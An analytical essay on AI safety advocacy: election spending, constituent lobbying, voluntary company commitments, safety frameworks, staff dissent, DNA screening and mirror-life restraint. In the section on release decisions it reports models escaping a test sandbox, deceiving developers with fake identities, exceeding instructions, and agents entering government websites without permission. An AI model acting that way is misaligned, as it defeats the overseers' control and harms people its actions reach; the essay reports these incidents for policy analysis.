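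Safety-minded donors had lost an expensive primary before. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that promoted pandemic prevention, spent more than $10 million supporting him, or roughly $800 for each vote he received. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Flynn won about 18 per cent of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas.

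Flynn was a newcomer, and many voters first heard of him through advertisements funded by a billionaire living in the Bahamas. His rivals made that funding an issue. Bores was a stronger candidate, with a record in the state legislature that included sponsoring a law, but he also lost. Each candidate might have done worse without the money, so the defeats do not show that it had no effect. They do show that spending more than $10 million does not guarantee a win even in a primary, where money should have the best chance of mattering because voters cannot simply follow their party.

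Flynn's defeat left Congress without a specialist in pandemic prevention, since his rivals had not built their campaigns on the subject. In New York, by contrast, both leading candidates supported AI safety, so Public First spent about $15 million on a choice between two people who might vote the same way. It could have spent that money on a race in which the candidates disagreed.

### Why win rates mislead

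Political groups often advertise their win rates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI networks, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races this year, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates these races by how close they were, and finds that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

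The right comparison is with the number of races that its candidates would have won anyway:

**effect on wins = actual wins − expected wins without the money**

Suppose a group backs 80 candidates who each have a 97.5 per cent chance of winning and 20 who each have an even chance. If its money has no effect, it can still expect 78 wins from the first set and ten from the second, and can then announce an 88 per cent success rate.

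A group may still benefit from supporting candidates who are sure to win. The donation will not change who sits in Congress, but it may improve the donor's access afterwards, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests. White argues that cryptocurrency groups back sure winners both to reward loyalty and to raise their own win rates. Leading the Future similarly spent about $10 million on the general election in the autumn, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

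A high win rate can also make politicians afraid. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which gave other legislators reason to worry. This year the industry spent $64 million to stop him returning to the Senate, and he won. If legislators were afraid because they believed the money decides elections, Brown's victory should have weakened that fear.

The same caution applies to losses. A group that enters only very close races, or that supports underdogs, will lose often even if it adds several points to each candidate's vote share. To learn whether their money worked, safety donors would need to compare results with forecasts made before they spent it, over many races and more than one election.

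### How little campaigns persuade

Experiments on voters give another reason to doubt that advertising won many seats. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate was that campaign contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance, so the AI networks' focus on primaries seems sensible.

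Longer conversations can change people's attitudes, but only slightly. In deep canvassing, a trained visitor spends about ten minutes on the doorstep, asking about the voter's own experiences and listening without judgement. Broockman and Kalla have tested it on attitudes to transgender people and immigrants. In their 2020 experiments, it shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of public opinion to about the 53rd. The change lasted for months, which is unusual, but a campaign would need a very large number of visitors to shift national opinion this way.

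People may be easier to persuade about AI, because fewer voters have a settled opinion on it. But a campaign with a modest budget will probably achieve more by helping its supporters contact their representatives than by trying to persuade everyone else.

### Calls and emails from constituents

Legislators seem to listen to constituents more than to organisations. Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them.

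Daniel Bergan's experiments found larger effects. In New Hampshire, Bergan (2009) worked with a campaign for smoke-free workplaces and randomly chose which legislators would receive emails from supporters. A table in the essay *Writing Your Representatives* lists an average of three messages and an effect of 20 percentage points on support for the bill.

Bergan and Richard Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to adopt policies against bullying. They randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls from real constituents, or none (LSE, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, 2015). Being called raised the probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. The legislators who received the most calls responded no more strongly than the others who were called, although the study was too small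 to show much about differences between these groups.

ControlAI's supporters have tried something similar on a larger scale. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list live in Britain. These British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which produced the five to ten signatures that lgonza credits to constituents.

A simple calculation helps to compare the three campaigns. For the experiments, it is:

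**contacts per extra supporter = contacts per legislator ÷ increase in the probability of support**

| Campaign | Contacts | Effect | Contacts per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, emails | about 3 per legislator | 20 points | 15 |
| Michigan, phone calls | about 22 per legislator | 12 points | about 180 |
| ControlAI in Britain, emails | over 10,000 in total | 5–10 signatures | at least 1,000–2,000 |

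The British figure is an estimate without a control group, so it is less reliable than the other two. It also leaves out indirect effects. For example, an MP who has had a dozen emails about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a briefing, and a signature that follows will then be attributed to the briefing rather than the emails.

Part of the gap is probably due to constituency size. The New Hampshire House has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, so each represents roughly 3,500 residents, and three emails are noticeable. A British MP represents about 30 times as many people, and a member of the US House more than 200 times as many. Bergan's campaigns also concerned bills that legislators were about to vote on, while ControlAI wanted signatures on a general statement about an unfamiliar danger.

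Another explanation is that emails have become too easy to send. Letters took effort to write, so receiving many of them showed that people cared. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that a large number of easily sent messages no longer shows this, and that legislators now rely more on whether they trust the sender. In a survey of state legislators, the volume of messages made no difference to their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. Politicians may not describe their own behaviour accurately, so Bergan's experiments are better evidence that contact can work. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that a method that worked with three emails in 2009 will work proportionally better with three thousand today. AI makes the problem worse because a chatbot can write a different letter for each supporter to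 send.

A campaign for the three-day incident rule would therefore probably gain more from asking 20 constituents of each undecided committee member to phone the member in the week before the vote than from 10,000 identical emails to the whole Parliament.

### Support in polls and priority for voters

Polls show broad public support for restrictions on AI. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) links to a poll in which most Americans wanted federal safety standards and an off switch under human control. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area. But when pollsters ask people to name the country's most important issues, AI ranks far below prices, jobs, health care and immigration, although it is rising quickly.

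Politicians have to consider both the number of people who hold a view and how many would change their vote because of it:

**votes at stake = share of voters who hold the view × share of them who would switch over it**

Suppose 70 per cent of voters want an AI safety law, but only 2 per cent of those would switch candidates over it. Those switchers make up 1.4 per cent of all voters. If 20 per cent of voters oppose the law and a tenth of them would switch, the opposing switchers make up 2 per cent, and a politician who wants to be re-elected should side with the opponents. Something like this happened with gun control. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted wider background checks for gun buyers, but the Senate blocked the change.

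According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided AI. This suggests that the networks' strategists did not expect the subject to move many votes. Winning a race with advertisements about other subjects may gain a network an ally in Congress, but it gives neither the candidate nor other politicians new evidence about whether voters care about AI or support the network's position.

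Other campaigners talked about AI openly. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates from both parties over their positions on it, and backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. El-Sayed, who won, called for a ban on superintelligence and a new federal AI agency, but connected AI to jobs and the cost of living. His victory shows that a candidate can take a strong position on AI and still win, although many Democrats won difficult races that year.

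Data centres are the clearest case of AI changing how people vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about them helped Democrats in several important races. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Because each ballot measure covers a single subject, voters don't have to weigh it against other priorities, as they do when choosing a candidate.

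This anger may not help much with catastrophic risks. People in the Gallup poll mainly objected to the effect on the environment and their quality of life, which a politician can address by moving the data centre to another county without changing the developer's safety practices. Campaigners for an incident-reporting rule can use the public's distrust of AI companies to get people to listen, but they still have to persuade them that the rule would help.

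### The risk of making AI a party issue

An issue may gain priority fastest when one party adopts it and attacks the other over it. Shaunna Thomas, director of Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders and the Trump administration disagree with most Americans about AI, and called this "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into". Once Democrats control Congress, their leaders can bring a bill to the floor if they think it will win them votes.

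Democrats will still be short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate, so the bill will need Republican votes to pass. Leading the Future, which has supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, made the same point when Curi asked for its response. The group has an interest in slowing strict regulation, but it is right about the vote count. Once Republicans see AI safety as a Democratic cause, those who privately agree with it will have to explain to their own voters why they are helping the other side. Trump's allies have already begun attacking Anthropic and the safety advocates connected with effective altruism.

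Supporting candidates from both parties is the usual protection against this, and Public First has a separate arm for each. The November results made that harder, because several of the Republicans it might have relied on will not be in Congress. Criticising both parties has its own drawback. When Guardrails Alliance campaigned against some Democrats, other Democrats complained that this could elect Republicans less likely to regulate AI.

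Primaries offer a partial solution because a contest within one party can make AI more prominent without setting the parties against each other. In the New York race, the safety network's candidate lost, but the winner also supported AI safety. A Republican primary would be a better test of this approach, since a federal law now lacks the Republican votes it needs to pass.

Data centres, jobs and the president's friendships with technology executives had made AI a party-political issue before most safety groups spent anything, so campaigners can't keep it out of party politics just by staying quiet. A broad law on frontier AI will struggle to get time in Congress without public demand, so some partisan conflict is probably worth accepting to pass one, provided that advocates keep working with the Republicans who remain interested.

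Both parties and the industry already support DNA synthesis screening, and few voters have heard of it. A high-profile election campaign would add little to that support and could draw screening into the bitter arguments Americans still have about Covid-19.

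## Changing decisions inside companies, laboratories and funders

Companies, laboratories and funders make many choices that no law yet covers, such as when to release a model, which DNA orders to refuse and which experiments to pay for. An AI company can postpone a release as soon as its chief executive agrees, whereas a federal law on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate. Methods of influencing these organisations' choices differ mainly in who has to act and what the organisation loses by refusing.

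| Method | Who must act | What refusing costs the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Executives who sign it, and staff who carry it out | Bad publicity, and a government more inclined to legislate |
| Published safety framework | Company leaders and safety teams | Embarrassment; in California, a possible fine for a large developer that breaks its own plan |
| Outside rating | Executives who care about the score | A low public score |
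| Staff dissent | Employees whom the company cannot easily replace | Resignations, leaks and delayed work |
| Investors and customers | Those with large holdings or contracts | Capital or sales |
| Professional norm | Researchers in the same field | Reputation, collaborators and publications |
| Funder's condition | The funder's managers | The grant |

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to report what the models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

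The July version of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models that the promises never covered. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the same company's previous best, which closed that gap for the companies that joined in September.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They scored each of the 16 companies on the evidence it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored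 zero.

Companies scored zero where the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could protect its model weights well but score zero because it kept its methods secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. High scores are hard to interpret too, because the six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and may already have been doing much of what they promised. The study therefore measures how much companies disclosed about keeping their promises, and cannot show whether the promises changed what they did.

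The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish a report six months after signing that lists the steps they took to meet each commitment. This would take little effort, and outsiders could at least see which companies had nothing to report.

### Safety frameworks and their scores

Companies made their next major promise, which was easier to check, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. A framework describes which dangers a company will test for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The signatories, who eventually numbered 20, also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

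Companies that signed the Seoul commitment promised to write an AI safety framework by a set date. Only four companies had frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Twelve had them by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies. The commitment probably got some companies to write a framework sooner, because it had a deadline and anyone could see who had missed it, though those that missed it faced no formal penalty.

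In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it matched the highest-scoring company on each of the 65 criteria. SaferAI's own ratings give slightly different figures, with 35 per cent for the best company and 59 per cent for the combination.

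The combined score suggests that companies could improve a lot without inventing anything new. The gap between the combined score (75 per cent) and the median (20 per cent) is widest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Other industries solved many of these problems long ago, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The combined score for analysing and evaluating risks is only 39 per cent, because no company does that well. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

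Many of the promises are also too vague to break. Most companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who would decide. Several measure their risks relative to competitors', so if one company lowers its standards, others can follow without breaking their own rules. The penalties in California's SB 53 make these promises more serious, but also give companies' lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

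SaferAI scored written frameworks, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Whether ratings change companies' behaviour is uncertain. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

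### The Accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

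The dates improve on the 2023 commitments because in January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But whether hiring an auditor reduces risk depends on what the auditor may examine, who sees the findings and what happens if they are bad. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor also has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. In a field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and double-checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors have no equally simple quantity to measure,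 which probably gives them more room to please a client. The White House could copy the Gujarat system by assigning auditors itself and having the six companies pay into a shared fund.

Companies may keep voluntary promises because they fear stricter rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Such a threat can improve compliance only while companies believe it, and Trump's stated opposition to robust regulation makes it less believable.

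### What staff can force a company to do

AI companies depend on researchers they cannot quickly replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. The episode shows that nearly unanimous staff can force a board to reverse a decision, but these employees wanted to keep their leader, and many owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. Slowing a company down, by contrast, would put the value of employees' shares at risk.

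In 2018 Google's staff persuaded the company to act against its commercial interests. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon gave the work to other companies, and Google withdrew its promise in 2025.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Signing a letter that one's employer supports takes little courage, and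 this one demanded nothing from the companies.

### Did any release decision change?

In early August, OpenAI paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, and delayed its wider release after finding it much better at cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Later that month it slowed its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed testing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This reference to the framework is some of the best evidence that a published framework can affect a company's decisions, although the incident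 alone might have been enough to cause the slowdown.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The model had done badly on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend (alignment). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

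Staff helped change at least one release decision, mainly by running tests and reporting the results, which was their job, rather than by threatening to leave. OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day to sign the Accord.

The delay was short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next model, on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled release had been due. The company had said it would fix the faults in later versions built on the same base model. A few weeks can be enough to fix a specific fault, but the earlier delay to GPT-6 Astra left serious problems unfixed. After the model's release, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations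 more often than previous OpenAI models. In one simulation, it created fake identities to deceive software developers.

Mills (2026) described a much broader disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in late November. More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and others favoured keeping the strongest ones for internal use. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety. These accounts cannot establish how common each view is, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

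OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the start of one recent model's training to improve security. No release is publicly known to have changed because of the article, but it came out less than two weeks ago. The companies could also have made these changes because of the same test results that alarmed their employees.

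Unreleased models can also be dangerous. The model that escaped its sandbox had never gone on sale, and Mills lists the Hugging Face hack among the incidents that unreleased models caused. A company that agrees to its staff's demand not to release a dangerous model may still use it internally to write code and design its successor. Employees concerned about loss of control therefore need to influence training and internal use as well as release, even though customers and journalists can see much less of what happens there.

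Employees also risk more by dissenting than most outside campaigners do. They can lose their jobs, their unsold shares and their access to the information that makes their opinion valuable. OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten former employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised it, and dropped the threat within days of press reports in May 2024. Governments can put pressure on a company without these risks. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

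### Investors and customers

Investors and customers could use their money to reward caution, but in September they mostly did the opposite. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson saw signs that investors disliked the talk of safety problems. This reaction weakens the theory that OpenAI cancelled the release to make its technology seem more impressive, since it could expect to lose business.

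Outside shareholders have even less power at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and at Meta, where the founders hold a majority of the votes. Large customers have a better chance of changing a company's decisions. A bank or hospital group could refuse to buy an AI agent until an independent tester had examined it, and the seller might lose a contract worth millions. But such a buyer would mainly care about failures that could hurt its own business, and has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

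### How DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily

DNA suppliers began screening orders long before any government required them to. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Under a shared protocol, its members compare each requested gene with a database of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match, and check that the customer is a genuine researcher with a plausible need. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making genes.

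A supplier that refuses to join loses little. It may even gain customers, because screening takes staff time and can delay harmless orders. Competition strengthens the incentive to skip screening as prices fall. If expert review costs an average of $5 per order, it takes up 1 per cent of a $500 order but 5 per cent of a $100 one, so a supplier that skips it can undercut its rivals by a larger percentage. Non-profits now offer free screening software, which lowers the cost, but experts still need to examine matches.

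The quality of voluntary screening also varies, and outsiders rarely test it. When Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. A company can truthfully say that it screens every order even if a determined customer can evade the screening.

The consortium has lasted 17 years, although screening brings its members no extra revenue. Suppliers have a strong interest in not being the company that sold a virus to a terrorist, and the cost per order has been small enough for large firms to accept. Consortium members cannot impose the same cost on their rivals, which helps explain why the industry supports government rules.

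### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

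In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safety measures, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than they thought. They also asked funders not to pay for such work. Several of the 38 had worked towards mirror life, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up a federally funded project to build a mirror cell.

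The warning was unusually credible because the scientists who gave it had changed their minds and were arguing against their own research. A biosecurity campaigner asking for the same ban would have had to convince specialists that an outsider understood their field.

Funders responded fairly quickly. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several in the United States confirmed they would not support attempts to create mirror life, or said that the synthetic biology they funded should avoid enabling it. The European Union, the US and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but Science Focus reports that no research group is now known to be working on one. Germany's biosafety commission separately examined the scientists' analysis in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Leading scientists in China, the US and Europe now agree that nobody should make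 mirror bacteria.

The authors also set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to bring researchers, officials and critics together. Meetings followed in California, Paris and Manchester, and one that the fund supported in Arizona and Nevada drew more than 125 participants, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one scientist thought the analysis needed to say more about how immune systems could respond and which drugs might work.

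There is strong evidence that the risk analysis changed decisions. Specialists abandoned a research goal and explained why, and funders ruled out funding a subject that few people had previously considered dangerous. The effect on risk is harder to judge. Experts thought mirror bacteria were still 10 to 30 years away, so nobody would have made them by now even without a warning.

The funders' promises may also be less firm than they sound. In June 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* still treated it as an open question whether any of these funders would formally restrict or oversee mirror biology research by the end of 2030. A statement by one manager may not bind their successor, so NTI's *Risky Business* recommends using the Bio Funders Compact to restrict funding for high-risk mirror biology.

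### When restraint holds

Mirror life differs from frontier AI mainly in how little people have to give up by stopping. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, writes in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it "can think of no beneficial application" for them. The field was also small and had little funding, so most of its researchers could move to related work without losing their careers.

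A company that cares only about its own finances will hold back a product if:

**profit lost by waiting < company's own expected loss from releasing it + cost of breaking its promise**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost its developer $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. Releasing it would also break a safety promise and cost $100 million in lost goodwill, bringing the total to $600 million. If rivals are about to release similar models, waiting three months might lose the company $3 billion, so it releases the model. If every rival waits too, the danger is the same but customers have nowhere better to go, so waiting might cost only $400 million and the company holds back.

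| | Mirror bacteria | DNA screening | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What restraint costs | Very little today | Staff time and some orders | Revenue, and possibly the lead over rivals |
| Who could break it | A few specialist laboratories | Any supplier | Any leading developer, and later its followers |
| Whether outsiders would notice | Probably, from grants and papers | Only by placing test orders | Usually for releases, often not for training or internal use |
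| Who pays for the work | Mostly public and charitable funders | Customers who want DNA cheaply and quickly | Investors and customers who reward better models |

Voluntary restraint on AI can still work for a few weeks, or when a fault would embarrass the company that released the product. It is much less likely to last if one developer has to fall behind for a year while the others continue. Advocates therefore have good reason to seek joint commitments from several companies, with outside checks on compliance. Competitors that agree to delay products may break competition law, so they might need a government's permission as well as its help with checking. This makes the request in the July letter more useful than it first appears, even though the signatories gave up little by making it.

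Restraint on mirror life could also become harder. Mirror-image proteins might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them could also help someone build a mirror bacterium. The Venter Institute says that chemists can already make what medicine needs without such an organism. But at the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of research might unintentionally make mirror life possible sooner. Scientists therefore have to decide which useful work to give up, and they have found that much harder to agree on than a ban on the bacterium itself. National Academies slides from 2025 list possible limits, including preventing the construction of mirror genomes and monitoring purchases of short mirror-DNA strands. If mirror medicines become profitable, companies will be able to fund the research themselves, and a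 charity's refusal to fund it will matter much less.

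## Why many proposals never reach a decision

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria took their request to funders themselves, but many AI proposals have nobody to do that. The heads of two advocacy groups, one in Washington and one in France, argue that AI policy has far more ideas than people to present them to decision-makers. Both had an interest in persuading donors of this, but they give figures that others can examine.

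### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small organisation that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In 2025 he estimated that 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates were working on American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count people. He classified a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He classified managers and support staff by their organisation's main work, and left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and CAIP's own staff.

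The ratio is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Many of the classifications were snap judgements, and he shares the list of names only with people he trusts, so outsiders can't easily check them. But moderate errors would not reverse the result. Counting all ten CAIP staff as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. Adding the 64 research staff of three British organisations, whose work Americans also use, raises it to 4.8. When he accounted for researchers who also do some advocacy, the ratio was still nearly three.

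The count is about 18 months old. ControlAI has since begun its American campaign, and safety-minded donors have put tens of millions of dollars into elections. The ratio has probably fallen, although election spending does not fund the work of taking a draft bill to a committee.

Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because research changes policy mainly by making advocates more effective. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A thousand builders can keep a surveyor busy, but a crew of two should both be building. A simple model captures the argument:

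**proposals carried = advocates × (1 + r × researchers)**

Here *r* is the fraction by which each researcher raises every advocate's output. The table shows the result for a field of 12 people.

| Researchers and advocates | Proposals carried if r = 0.1 | Proposals carried if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| 6 and 6 | 9.6 | 24 |
| 3 and 9 | 11.7 | 22.5 |

The best split in this model never has more researchers than advocates, however large *r* is. But the model assumes that research has no other use. One good finding can help every advocate for years, and the trials of research briefings suggest that researchers can sometimes influence officials directly. Research can also show that a proposal would do harm, in which case promoting it faster makes things worse. The ratio is a good reason to look for neglected proposals, but a funder can't use it to work out how many researchers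 should move into advocacy.

### Eleven orphaned policies

Green-Lowe also listed eleven orphaned policies. Five of them show what was missing.

| Proposal | What already existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies promise to share extreme profits with the public | A 2020 paper with suggested profit brackets | Wording for a company's charter |
| Competition officials let rival developers agree on safety standards | A 2021 legal proposal | A waiver letter for an official to sign |
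| Developers must carry insurance | Papers on the benefits | The minimum cover, the exclusions and a draft policy |
| The US and China set up a hotline for AI incidents | A 2024 article | Who would staff it, and what to do if nobody answers |
| Governments track large clusters of AI chips | Technical papers and a new bill | Inspectors, penalties and cost estimates |

The other six were about legal liability, visas for AI researchers, public money for safety research, autonomous weapons, industry standards, and outside researchers' access to models.

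The list depends on what one person had heard of, as he acknowledges, and some of the proposals listed as orphans had at least one backer. For example, California's SB 1047 had included changes to liability law, and CAIP itself had endorsed the chip bill.

His remedy is for researchers to draft the documents that an institution would adopt. A useful bill may be only three pages long, and a busy congressional aide can do more with it than with a long paper on the advantages of various approaches. Drafting also forces writers to make choices. Congressional offices that saw CAIP's model bill often asked which department would run the proposed safety office. CAIP's staff talked to employees of the federal standards agency, learned that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. They probably would not have learned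 this from academic papers.

A white paper can be almost as useful if it specifies the office, the staff and the budget. Drafting is not enough on its own, since many of the unsuccessful reformers in the study of 98 Washington issues had also drafted legislative language.

### The political will argument

In the summer of 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, made a broader version of the argument. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, contends that governments and companies already know of many worthwhile safety measures and do not adopt them because the people in charge do not believe the danger is real. He describes a ladder that a policymaker has to climb:

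- Level 0: knows that serious people think there is a big problem
- Level 1: is convinced that AI threatens human survival
- Level 2: actively works to reduce that threat
- Level 3: does so even alone or at a political cost

He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached even Level 0. He also believes that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, but this is a guess, as he has not met most of them.

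Segerie's figure for Congress is firmer. Forty members, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). In later answers to readers he gave the number as 39, including 18 Republicans. A public remark does not show what a member believes, and Segerie places these members at Level 0 or 1. He counts only about three at Level 3.

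He adds that the number has grown from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every five and a half months. These statements can't both be true of the whole period, because at that rate three members in early 2023 would have become more than 400 by mid-2026. Growth from five to 40 takes three doublings, or more than a year for each. The faster rate may describe a recent surge, but either way a short trend in politicians' remarks is a poor basis for a forecast.

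Segerie also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "takeover" appeared in one, "superintelligence" in 15 and "cyber" in 518. A reader then used an AI model to search for ideas rather than particular words and found that 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, raised concerns about loss of control. Segerie replied that only about nine of these described a threat to humanity's survival. The keyword search had greatly understated concern about loss of control, but his narrower claim about threats to humanity's survival still held.

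His ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate is the same 2025 estimate, so using it in both arguments does not make it more reliable. He warns readers that he runs an organisation that does the kind of work he recommends.

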